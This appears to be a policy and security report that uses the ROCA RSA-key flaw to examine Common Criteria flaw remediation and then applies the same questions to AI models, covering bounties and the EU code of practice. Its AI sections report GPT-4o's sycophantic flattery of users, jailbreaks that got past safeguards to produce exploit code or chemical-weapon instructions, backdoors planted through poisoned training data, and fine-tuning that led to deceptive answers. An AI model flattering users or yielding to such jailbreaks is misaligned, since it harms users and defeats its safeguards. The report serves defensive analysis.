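Attackers can divide the guesses among many machines. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) gives a worst case of 17 days on 1,000 rented machines for a 2,048-bit key. Longer keys are not always safer, because the library used the same M for 2,048-bit and 3,072-bit keys but a much larger one for 4,096-bit keys. A larger M gives the attacker more information about the key.

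### Discovery and disclosure

One affected chip, the M7892 B11, was first certified on September 11, 2012, according to *Comparing certificates* on sec-certs, a website and research tool for analysing certification records. The chip's 2015 certificate had a high assurance level, EAL6, and included ALC_FLR.1, according to sec-certs' *Infineon Security Controller M7892 B11*.

The researchers found the flaw at the end of January 2017 and told Infineon on February 1. They agreed to wait eight months before announcing it. They published a description and testing tools on October 16, and the full method about two weeks later.

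The delay may have given owners less protection than it appeared to. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange (blog.cr.yp.to, 2017) set out to reconstruct the attack from the limited announcement. According to SecurityWeek, they succeeded and made it 5% to 25% faster. They noted that a research paper from August 2016 had already revealed the unusual pattern in Infineon's keys, and guessed that serious attackers had found the flaw years earlier. Their guess is informed speculation and does not show that an attack took place.

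BSI issued a new certificate for the M7892 B11 on September 5, 2017, according to sec-certs, seven months after Infineon learned of the flaw. The title of the report by BSI (2017) still lists version 1.02.013 of the RSA library, which Nemec and colleagues identified as the likely source of the flaw. The title does not show whether BSI restricted use of the key-generation function. Infineon says it developed the correction in close cooperation with the certification body, so BSI may already have known about the flaw.

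### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to sign documents and vote online, and a public directory holds the cards' public keys. Nemec and colleagues tested keys from 130,152 randomly chosen citizens and found that 71,417, about 55%, were weak. All 4,414 e-residents in their sample had weak keys, while none of the 30,471 mobile-phone identity users did. The team estimated that the whole population had at least hundreds of thousands of weak keys. State officials reported no evidence of identity theft, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017).

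*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs why the warning reached Estonia late. An Austrian e-health provider sent a memo to all EU members on June 20, 2017. The memo named two affected card products and the company that assembled them, but not Infineon. The Estonian government did not learn that its cards were affected until early September, shortly before municipal elections with online voting.

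A careful reader of the memo could still have missed the connection to Estonia's card. Janovsky and colleagues started from the certificates of the two named products, found the Infineon chips inside them, and then found more than 100 other certificates that cited those chips. Estonia's card was not among them because it used a different Infineon chip with the same software library. The researchers had to search for the library itself to find the link. A configuration list that identifies every library by version would make such a search much quicker, as long as the warning also identifies the library.

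ALC_FLR.3 might have helped, but perhaps not enough. It would have required Infineon to send its warning to registered users, who would mostly have been card makers. Estonia bought finished cards, so it would have had to register with Infineon itself or rely on its card maker to pass the warning on. At least one current Infineon chip is still certified only to ALC_FLR.1, under a BSI certificate that runs until July 2030.

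### The repair

Infineon wrote a new key-generation function and supplied new firmware for its Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), security chips that help verify what software a computer is running. Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu released updates or instructions for their products.

Many smartcards were harder to repair because the library was in permanent memory. Nemec and colleagues recommended generating keys on another device and importing them, or using a key length that their attack could not break. CRoCS also suggested switching to elliptic-curve keys, which ROCA does not affect. Estonia suspended the affected cards' certificates in November 2017 and let holders renew them with elliptic-curve keys.

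The TPM flaw also affected attestation, which a developer might rely on before releasing model weights to a partner. Nemec and colleagues warned that an attacker who broke a TPM's attestation key could forge reports and start altered software unnoticed. Infineon replied that the TPM's basic identity key was safe because the factory generated it with a different method. Keys the TPM generated later could still be weak.

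### What the evaluation could have caught

The verdicts in this table are inferences from how the flaw worked.

| Part of the evaluation | Could it have caught ROCA? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability analysis | Yes | A cryptographer could have calculated how few primes the formula allows, or found the pattern in sample keys |
| Design and source-code review | Yes, if the reviewer questioned the formula | Code can match its design exactly when the design is weak |
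| Functional tests | Unlikely | The keys encrypted and signed correctly |
| Tests of the random number generator | No | The flaw does not depend on a faulty generator |
| Configuration management | No | Accurate records would show the right version of a weak library |
| Site security and delivery | No | Nobody had tampered with the chip |

The life-cycle requirements could therefore help people trace and correct ROCA but were very unlikely to reveal it, because even a perfect site audit would have checked how well Infineon protected its formula, not whether the formula was weak.

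Infineon says that nobody found a mathematical weakness during certification. That was a missed opportunity, because Nemec and colleagues found the pattern without access to the source code. They also point to a similar published method by Joye and Paillier, which chooses a random value where Infineon used the constant 65537 and is not vulnerable to the same attack. A reviewer who compared the two methods might have asked why Infineon used a constant.

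Nemec and colleagues state that Infineon supplied the library for certification only as compiled files, but Common Criteria requires developers to give evaluators the source code of security functions from EAL4 up, so the statement may describe what card makers received. Their wider criticism is more convincing. Evaluators give a product credit when its design is hard for attackers to obtain, which encourages developers to keep designs secret. Secrecy may slow some attackers, but it also keeps independent researchers from finding a flaw before millions of chips contain it.

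### What a patch does to a certificate

A certificate covers one version of a product, so a corrected version is initially uncertified. Assurance continuity is the Common Criteria process for extending a certificate to a changed product. The developer describes each change and its security effects in an impact analysis report. If the certification body agrees that the changes are minor, it publishes a maintenance report. A major change requires a re-evaluation, although the laboratory can reuse its earlier results for the unchanged parts.

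Maintenance does not update the vulnerability analysis. A product could receive a maintenance report this year even if nobody has tested it against attacks discovered since its original evaluation.

The next certificate for the M7892 B11, from BSI (2018), lists the RSA library as version 1.02.013 or 2.07.003. The certificate issued in November 2020 also lists both. Listing both could be reasonable, because the flaw affected only key generation, and a card maker could use the old library with imported keys. But a buyer who checked only that the chip had a current certificate would not know which version it contained.

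The EU's EUCC scheme tries to make urgent patches easier. Its 2024 regulation lets a developer have a patch procedure evaluated with the original product. The laboratory checks that the update mechanism works as claimed and that separate parts of the product can change without affecting the security of the TOE. The developer can then release patches under that procedure and has five working days to take the step listed in the table.

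| What the patch changes | What the developer does | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Functions outside the TOE | Reports the patch to the certification body | None |
| Something minor, of a kind agreed in advance | Sends the patch to the laboratory for review | The certification body considers a new version |
| A confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | Sends the patch for re-evaluation, and may release it at the same time | The certification body begins new certification work |

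If a newly discovered vulnerability is not critical but needs a major change, the developer must follow the ordinary review process. The European Commission's December 2025 amendment revised the scheme's rules on assurance continuity, so developers should check the details against the consolidated text.

ROCA would probably have fallen under the last row of the table. Infineon could then have released new TPM firmware without waiting for the laboratory. The rule would not have helped cards with the library in permanent memory, because they cannot be patched.

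### Vulnerabilities in 5,356 certified products

Janovsky and colleagues also looked for vulnerabilities across the whole catalogue of certified products. They collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and matched the product names and versions with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. When two of the researchers checked the results for 100 certificates by hand, 89% of the matches were correct.

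The researchers found at least one published vulnerability for 362 certificates, or about 7%. The true figure is probably higher, because the method could match only 13% of certificates to a product in the database, and many vulnerabilities never get an entry. About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. Some of those products may already have been patched, but this is often unclear from the certification documents.

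The researchers then tested whether products that met stricter requirements had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. They left out smartcards, the main type of product affected by ROCA, because manufacturers rarely report smartcard flaws to the database. The numbers below are rank correlations, where −1 means stricter requirements always go with fewer or milder vulnerabilities, and 0 means no relationship.

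| Requirement | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Configuration management scope (ALC_CMS) | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Configuration management capabilities (ALC_CMC) | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage (ATE_COV) | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing (ATE_IND) | −0.05 | −0.29 |
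| Functional specification (ADV_FSP) | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Flaw remediation (ALC_FLR) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Stricter requirements had almost no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities. The correlation with severity is clearer. Janovsky and colleagues call it strong, although correlations of this size are usually considered modest.

The study's correlations do not show that configuration management prevents severe flaws, because they cannot separate its effect from those of other requirements. Most developers claim a whole assurance level, so strict configuration management usually comes with more testing and a deeper vulnerability analysis. Different types of product also tend to claim different levels. The study reports no result for site security (ALC_DVS).

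ALC_FLR showed no benefit on either measure, but it may still be useful. Its purpose is to get flaws corrected after someone finds them, and the study did not measure how quickly developers did so. A developer with good reporting procedures might even have more published vulnerabilities, because it hears about more flaws and announces them.

The study's evidence on corrections is less reassuring. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products that had acquired a vulnerability after certification. One left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the guidance to keep it switched off. Another, issued three years after certification, corrected three vulnerabilities that were public before the product was certified. Several included the claim that a vulnerability was outside the TOE, but the reasoning was in an impact analysis report that the public cannot read.

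### Laboratories that work for the vendor

Vendors choose and pay the laboratories that evaluate their products. Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues (2019), in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, describe a common criticism that this lets vendors look for an "easy" laboratory that charges less, works faster or checks less thoroughly. Janovsky and colleagues agree that laboratories have a conflict of interest, and add that outsiders can rarely repeat the tests because the methods and results are confidential.

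Certification bodies are meant to limit this problem by reviewing each laboratory's work. A laboratory that passed bad products could lose its approval and therefore its business. But the certification body depends largely on the laboratory's own records and may not notice the absence of a test that nobody thought to run.

ROCA is weak evidence for the criticism. The flaw was mathematically subtle, and no public evidence suggests that the laboratory was less thorough in order to please Infineon. A laboratory paid by the government might have missed it too. A better test would compare the later vulnerabilities of similar products evaluated by different laboratories, whereas the correlations above compare only requirements. Even so, assigning laboratories to vendors would remove the incentive to shop around, and vendors could still pay for the evaluations.

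### A review of how evaluations fail

In *SoK*, Patel (2026) sorts the problems of Common Criteria evaluations into nine types. Patel, a former evaluator, draws on public records and on work at one American laboratory between about 2019 and 2021. The review explains how failures happen but does not estimate how often they happen.

A vendor's documents may give a version number without linking it to the firmware the laboratory received. If the vendor changes the firmware during the evaluation, weeks of test records may no longer apply. A hash in the configuration list would show whether the firmware had changed, but the laboratory would still have to decide which tests to repeat.

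Another type is drift after certification. When the vendor releases a security patch, customers must either install it and leave the certified version, or keep the certified version with a known vulnerability. Settings also drift, for example when an administrator turns on an old encryption method for one customer and never turns it off. Nobody is responsible for noticing these changes. Patel recommends a command that reports whether a product is still in its evaluated configuration.

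According to Patel, product teams could prevent seven of the nine types by preparing better. The other two, drift and the limits of vulnerability analysis, follow from evaluating a fixed version for a limited time. Frequent updates make both worse. A certification body could instead certify the process that produces each version, or only a small core that rarely changes, but either would give customers less assurance about the version they use.

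An evaluator can test a product's supported encryption methods one by one, but cannot list and test every behaviour of an AI model inside a product. The model's version changes whenever its weights change, and people discover many of its failures only by using it. Patel considers it unclear what a security requirement for such a model should specify. A developer could still document how it handles flaw reports and corrections, so ALC_FLR is easier to apply to a model than most functional requirements are. But correcting a flaw in a released model raises other problems.

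### What a certificate promises

Defenders of Common Criteria can reply that a certificate was never a guarantee against flaws. BSI's certificates apply only to a specific version of a product in its evaluated configuration. Ferreira and colleagues report broad agreement that certification is unlikely to deliver the "vulnerability-free" products hoped for in early schemes. On this view, ROCA was a flaw discovered later in an already certified product, and the certificate was still an accurate record of what the laboratory had examined.

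This defends the certificate's wording better than it defends the evaluation. At EAL6, the laboratory must conclude that the product resists attackers with high attack potential. An attacker with a public key and $40,000 could break the chip's 2,048-bit keys without touching the card. The method was new in 2017, but the formula had always allowed too few possible primes, and the laboratory was supposed to check for that.

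## A flaw found in a model already released

Infineon corrected ROCA by writing a new key-generation function. A released AI model often has no single part an engineer could replace this way, because its behaviour comes from all of its weights together. But some flaws in an AI service are ordinary software faults, so the developer first has to work out what kind of flaw it has found.

### Five kinds of flaw

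ALC_FLR covers security flaws. Under Common Criteria's methodology, a developer can stop tracking a reported flaw once it has explained why the flaw is not relevant to security. For a model, whether a flaw is relevant depends on the Security Target (ST). If the ST claims that the model refuses to help with cyberattacks, a way around the refusals is a security flaw. The developer only has to explain in writing why the same workaround is not relevant if the ST covers just access control and the privacy of conversations.

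The times in this table are rough estimates for a model that the developer hosts itself.

| Flaw | Example | Does a correction exist? | Time to reach users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault in the serving stack (the programs that run the model and return its answers) | A storage error shows one customer another customer's answers | Yes, an ordinary patch | Hours to days |
| Harmful behaviour from training | The model encourages reckless decisions | Partly, because the developer can restore an older version but may need retraining to remove the behaviour | About a day for an older version, weeks or more for retraining |
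| A safeguard that fails | A reworded request gets past a classifier | Usually for the reported technique, rarely for every variation | Days to weeks |
| Corrupted training data | Poisoned web pages plant a backdoor | Yes, but the reliable one is to retrain without the data | Weeks to months |
| Theft of the weights | A copy runs on a stranger's servers | No, not for the stolen copy | Never |

A model trained on corrupted data is slow to fix because deleting a file does not remove its effect on the weights. Suppose the developer of the 90-day run learns after release that someone planted a backdoor by poisoning a file the run read on day 35. The developer would have to return to the last checkpoint before that file, if it kept one, then repeat about 55 days of training and redo the post-training. If it knows the backdoor's trigger, it can block requests containing the trigger within hours,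 but the backdoor stays in the model.

After model weights are stolen, the developer can fix the vulnerability the thief used, but this protects only the remaining copies. The thief can use the stolen copy to prepare attacks on the hosted model, which puts customers at greater risk. Customers would want to know about the theft, but ALC_FLR does not clearly require the developer to tell them, because a theft is not itself a flaw in the TOE.

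Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company corrected a safeguard. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak (a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards) that made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On June 12 the American government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. It then trained a new classifier and restored access on July 1. The 19 days between suspension and restored access are a poor measure of repair time, because they depended on when the government lifted the controls.

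Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. It considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. This is hard to reconcile with ALC_FLR.2, which requires the developer's procedures to lead to the "eventual, inevitable resolution" of every reported flaw. A developer could comply by treating each technique as a separate flaw, but people could still jailbreak the model after every report was closed. A better record would group related techniques and show whether new ones were becoming harder to find.

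### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

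OpenAI was not seeking a certificate, so it did not have to follow ALC_FLR. The table shows what an evaluator could take from OpenAI's published accounts and what she would still have to request.

| Step | Published evidence | Missing from the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Report | OpenAI monitored usage and user feedback for two days | The number of complaints, how they arrived and whether anyone received an answer |
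| Record | A description of the behaviour and its possible effects on mental health | Example conversations, how often the behaviour occurred, and an entry in a flaw-tracking system |
| Cause | Several training changes that probably combined badly | Tests that removed one change at a time |
| Correction | A new system prompt, then an earlier version of the model | The wording of the prompt and how much it helped |
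| Test | A rollback paced to keep the service stable | Measurements of sycophancy before and after each correction |
| Notice to users | Two public posts within a week of the release | Whether OpenAI contacted people who had received harmful answers |

The methodology requires a developer to describe a flaw in enough detail to reproduce it. OpenAI described the kind of behaviour to look for, but without example prompts an outsider could not have checked that the rollback removed it.

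During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Fortune (2025) reported another possible cause, a change to the system prompt. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the update's prompt, compared it with the one used after the rollback, and found changes that could explain the flattery. His comparison is hard to interpret because OpenAI had edited the prompt as a first correction. A configuration list with every revision of the prompt would have let an evaluator check which wording was used on each day.

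The update had looked good in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. None of the evaluations OpenAI used for launches measured sycophancy, so it probably had no standard test for Sunday night's correction either. OpenAI has since promised to add such evaluations and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when the other measurements look good.

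ALC_FLR probably would not have applied. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the sycophancy contradicted the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. An evaluator could use the Model Spec as a standard for calling the sycophancy a flaw. But ALC_FLR would cover it only if the ST included honest, unflattering answers among its security claims, and few developers would choose to make that claim. Without that claim, OpenAI could have closed the matter with a short note explaining that sycophancy was not a security flaw.

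OpenAI admits that it expected the change to be subtle and so did not announce the update in advance. It also admits that its release notes contained too little information. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, found the company's first post about the rollback "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

### Why a correction can cause new flaws

ALC_FLR.2 requires safeguards against corrections that introduce new flaws, and the developer must explain how it chooses the mix of analysis and testing for each correction. In ordinary software, an engineer can often work out which functions a changed line affects. But further training can adjust every weight in a model, and nobody can reliably predict which behaviours will change.

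*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes two experiments from 2025 by Betley and colleagues. In one, they fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the models became broadly misaligned even on prompts unrelated to programming. In the other, training on outdated bird names made models behave as if they belonged to the 19th century on other topics too. A developer who tested the models only on coding and birds would have missed both effects.

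*Behavioral Couplings* also shows that training on documents can create a link between two behaviours that appears only after later fine-tuning. A correction could therefore pass every test and still cause problems months later, when the developer makes another correction.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects across 67 behaviours in three open-weight models. Activation steering changes a model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights. The researchers built a matrix of how steering each behaviour affected the other 66, which gives 4,422 possible side effects per model. They found that side effects were common and often asymmetric. For example, making a model more polite might also make it more agreeable, but not the other way round.

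The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour the researchers were trying to change. They could predict the side effect's direction from the unsteered model much more accurately than with simple methods. If retraining worked the same way, a developer could decide in advance which behaviours to test most thoroughly. However, retraining changes the weights themselves, so its side effects may differ.

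*Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) is closer to the problem of correcting a released model. It tested an automatic detector on models that researchers had retrained in three ways:

- To remove knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, which can also damage a model's ordinary biology or chemistry.
- On vulnerable code, which can lead to harmful or deceptive answers on other subjects.
- On harmless material, which can make a model more willing to follow harmful instructions.

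The detector found side effects with up to 95% accuracy without the retraining data, so an evaluator could use it even if the developer kept that data secret. A developer should expect lower accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of side effects.

Some side effects are too odd for anyone to plan a test for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) lists differences between two versions of a model. The second version made more factual errors, contradicted itself and sometimes drifted into unrelated subjects such as K-pop.

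A side effect too rare to show up in testing can still affect many users. Suppose a correction causes one harmful answer in every 10,000 conversations. A tester would need about 30,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the rollback. If each had one conversation, the correction would cause 50,000 harmful answers in the first week. Releasing it to 1% of users first would reduce that to 500, but the developer would catch the problem only by measuring the right thing. OpenAI's small trial did not reveal the GPT‑4o problem because the users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

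### Hosted models and open weights

Under the methodology, a developer can get corrections to users in several ways, including through a website, by direct message or by arranging to install them for users. A developer that hosts its own model can install a correction for every user at once, as OpenAI did in about a day.

Withdrawal can be even faster. On June 12, the day of the government's order, Willison (2026) ran a script that repeatedly called Fable 5 through Anthropic's API. His access ended at 6:59 p.m. Pacific time.

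Corrections can take longer to reach customers who use a model through a partner. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services, it could promise only that access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow "as quickly as possible". When a developer gives its weights to a cloud host, the contract should therefore set a deadline for installing corrections.

ChatGPT's GPT-4o kept its name through five major updates in about a year, so a customer who had tested one version could not tell from the name that another had replaced it. Under Common Criteria, each corrected version would need its own reference. A user in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, asked for a change log and the option to defer or decline updates. That would help a hospital that needs to test each new version before relying on it. But a customer who declined a security correction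 could be left with a dangerous flaw, so the option makes more sense for changes in style.

With open weights, the developer can publish a corrected model and a warning, but each user must decide whether to download it. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Assurance Package for Flaw Remediation* (2024), an American document based on the previous edition of Common Criteria, calls for no correction process beyond replacing the whole product when the product's software cannot change. Updating weights is much the same, because the user replaces one complete set of files with another.

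The methodology requires only a reasonable expectation that users can obtain the information. A permanent notice on a website is enough for most users, although ALC_FLR.3 requires the developer to actively notify registered users. An open-weight developer could therefore fully meet this requirement even if every existing copy of the model remained uncorrected.

A flaw found after release is a bigger problem for models than for chips. The owner of a card with a key weakened by the ROCA flaw had good reason to replace it, but someone who uses an open model to plan attacks will prefer the version that refuses less. Corrections also don't reach fine-tuned versions made by other people, who would have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new weights.

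With open weights, a user who has kept the older files can return to them at any time, whereas ChatGPT's users had to wait for OpenAI to roll back GPT-4o. The developer of an open model can't roll it back for its users. Roetzer, a commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, said of the GPT-4o case that "you can't roll these things back" with an open-source model.

### Bounties and reporting channels in 2026

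Under the methodology, the developer is expected to process reports from anyone who submits them through the ALC_FLR.2 reporting channel, not only from users. But a developer could ignore a jailbreak that someone posted only on social media and still comply.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public (OpenAI, 2026), and in July it turned a temporary bounty for biological risks into an ongoing private programme (OpenAI, 2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, compared these with other developers' arrangements and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks.

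| Programme | What it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Misuse of AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and weaknesses in account controls | Attacks that hijack an agent must work at least half the time, and jailbreaks are excluded |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, for biological risks | Application and a non-disclosure agreement, with a reward of $50,000 |
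| Anthropic, weapons bounty | Jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Acceptance onto the programme and a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 for cyberattacks | Open to anyone without a non-disclosure agreement, but unpaid |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | Conventional security flaws, where a programme exists | Jailbreaks are excluded |

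A bounty programme can reasonably pay for only some flaws, but ALC_FLR.2 covers all reports of security flaws. An attack that hijacks an agent 10% of the time would fail OpenAI's 50% rule, although an attacker who sent it to 1,000 agents would succeed about 100 times. OpenAI may also reward other flaws if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", but a harmful behaviour that only retraining could remove might not qualify. A developer that claimed ALC_FLR.2 would need another route for reports that its bounty excludes.

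Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to non-disclosure agreements that prevent researchers from discussing a flaw even after the developer has fixed it. They also criticise developers for using unpublished rules to grade the severity of reports. Both authors have a stake, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence that its model would give instructions for a chemical weapon. He used the address that the company's bounty programme gives for such problems, and received only an automatic reply. If SpaceXAI had claimed ALC_FLR.2 for a model whose ST relied on the model's refusals, an evaluator could have asked what the company did with his report.

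### The proposal by Longpre and colleagues

In 2025, more than 30 researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed a common system for disclosing AI flaws. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, Longpre describes existing practice as "a little bit of the Wild West". According to MIT News, the proposal called for a standard flaw report, support from large AI companies for outside researchers, and a way to share flaws between companies. Stanford HAI adds that researchers would follow good-faith rules, such as avoiding harm to users and protecting their privacy.

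Sharing flaw reports is important because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. They surveyed 12 reporting systems and built FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that prepares one report for many recipients. A reporter must complete six fields and can add up to 30 more. The tool is still a demonstration, and only a few organisations have agreed to receive reports from it directly.

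Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing a jailbreak takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's new classifier is evidence that a defence can block the reported technique, but weaker evidence that it can block a whole class. Even if Google is right that fixes take long-term work, a developer needs reports to know what to work on.

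Developers may also fear that a written report will help someone sue them for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this fear could make companies reluctant to acknowledge reports. ALC_FLR would make the problem worse because it requires a record of every reported security flaw. Confidential access for evaluators might reduce the risk of publicity, but it would not necessarily keep the records out of court.

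A further difficulty is deciding how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 did in the Amazon report, yet that report led to the model's suspension. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor. It has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a severity scale with four criteria:

- How much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do.
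- How many kinds of attack it helps with.
- How easily someone could turn it into an attack.
- How easily someone could find or obtain it.

The scale resembles the Common Criteria rating of attack potential, but its first criterion compares a model with competing models. The same jailbreak could therefore receive a lower severity rating only because those other models had improved.

Coordinated disclosure is harder with open weights. It usually keeps a flaw secret until users have had time to install a fix, but if thousands of people hold uncorrected weights, publishing the jailbreak will help attackers however long the researcher waits. Keeping it secret indefinitely would leave honest users unaware of the risk. A reasonable compromise is to publish the type of flaw and the affected versions, but share the exact prompts only with developers and approved researchers.

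### A flaw-remediation procedure for a model

This procedure is inferred from ALC_FLR.3. The standard does not specify the time limit, the number of attempts, the emergency measures or the staged release.

1. Publish one address for flaw reports and accept reports from anyone. Give each report a number and a personal reply within three working days.
2. Try to reproduce the flaw 100 times. Record the prompts, the settings, the number of successes, and the hashes of the weights, classifiers and system prompt.
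3. Decide whether the flaw affects a security claim in the ST. If it does not, write down the reason and send the report to the team responsible for the model's general behaviour.
4. Limit the harm from a serious flaw before looking for its cause. Change the system prompt, block the request, restore an earlier version or suspend the service. Someone with the authority to do this should be on call at weekends.
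5. Trace the cause through the records of data, code and training changes. Label any untested explanation as a guess.
6. Test the correction on the original prompts, on variations of them and on a wide range of unrelated behaviours. If the release combines several changes, test them together. Someone who did not make the correction should decide whether to accept it, and expert testers' doubts should be able to block it.
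7. Release the correction under a new version number, to a small share of users first unless the flaw is urgent. Confirm that every cloud host has installed it. For open weights, replace the standard download and mark the old version as flawed.
8. Notify registered users directly and publish a notice for everyone else. State which versions had the flaw, on which dates, and what people should do about answers they have already received.
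9. Add the failing prompts to the permanent tests, and keep the flawed version in secure storage so that an evaluator can examine it.

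## Laws and guidance that already ask AI developers for this evidence

Common Criteria evaluation is voluntary for AI developers, so they don't have to adopt a flaw-remediation procedure like the one above to sell a model. However, several laws and guidance documents already require or recommend some of the same evidence, and they differ most in who checks it.

### The security commitments in the EU code

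The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice for meeting these duties. Signing it is voluntary. Providers may demonstrate compliance in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant to only a small number of providers, and the experts who led the drafting assumed between 5 and 15.

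The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, treats theft of the weights as a separate risk, which ALC_DVS does not clearly do. Signatories must protect a model until they publish its weights or securely delete them. This requirement would probably cover a checkpoint from an abandoned run that never led to a product. The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, so an old checkpoint could lose its protection when someone releases a more capable open model.

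Each signatory must set a Security Goal that names the attackers its measures should stop. These must include insiders, as well as outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Such outside groups resemble the criminal syndicates in RAND's SL3 and have far fewer resources than the billion-dollar operation assumed in the SL5 draft. The code also counts AI models among possible insiders, a threat ALC_DVS was not written to address.

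An appendix pairs objectives with measures, much as the MSSR does, and a signatory may replace a measure if the alternative achieves the same objective. For unreleased weights, the measures include:

- A secure registry of every device and location that holds a copy.
- Alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage.
- Encryption during storage and transport, with keys held on a TPM, the type of security chip that ROCA affected.
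- Decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not retain the data.
- Limits on who may enter data centres, and regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices.

The code also requires background checks on people who might gain access to the weights, a review of access rights at least every six months, and checks of training data for signs of tampering.

The code's demands on configuration records are lighter. Before placing a model on the market, the signatory must send a Model Report describing the model's versions, training method and system prompt to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers. Every update needs a version number and a changelog. The signatory must also keep a detailed description of the model's architecture and evaluations for at least ten years. But the code does not require a list of checkpoint hashes, random seeds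 or settings files, so an evaluator could use the registry to find every copy of the final weights and still be unable to trace them back to a corrupt data file from day 35.

The code requires encryption and an up-to-date registry for transfers, but not a signed manifest or an acceptance check by the recipient. Which transfers count is slightly unclear, because "unreleased" weights could mean weights that nobody has published or the weights of a model that is not yet on sale. The first reading fits better, because the duty to protect a model lasts until publication or deletion. On that reading, the registry would need to include the cloud host of a commercial model.

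The code is stricter than ALC_FLR about deadlines and narrower about what it covers. A signatory that learns its model was involved in a serious incident must send an initial report within a fixed time:

| Type of incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
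| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution and must include a root cause analysis with the inputs that led to the harm. The code also requires an incident report when weights are stolen, and this requirement fills a gap in ALC_FLR, the Common Criteria family for flaw remediation. A jailbreak that has not yet caused serious harm may never need a report under the code.

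### What the AI Office can check

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can request documents from a provider and evaluate a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to appoint independent experts and to request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. This is more than a Common Criteria laboratory can demand, since a laboratory works only for developers who hire it. But the article describes technical access to a model, and an expert cannot check the physical security of a data hall by querying the model.

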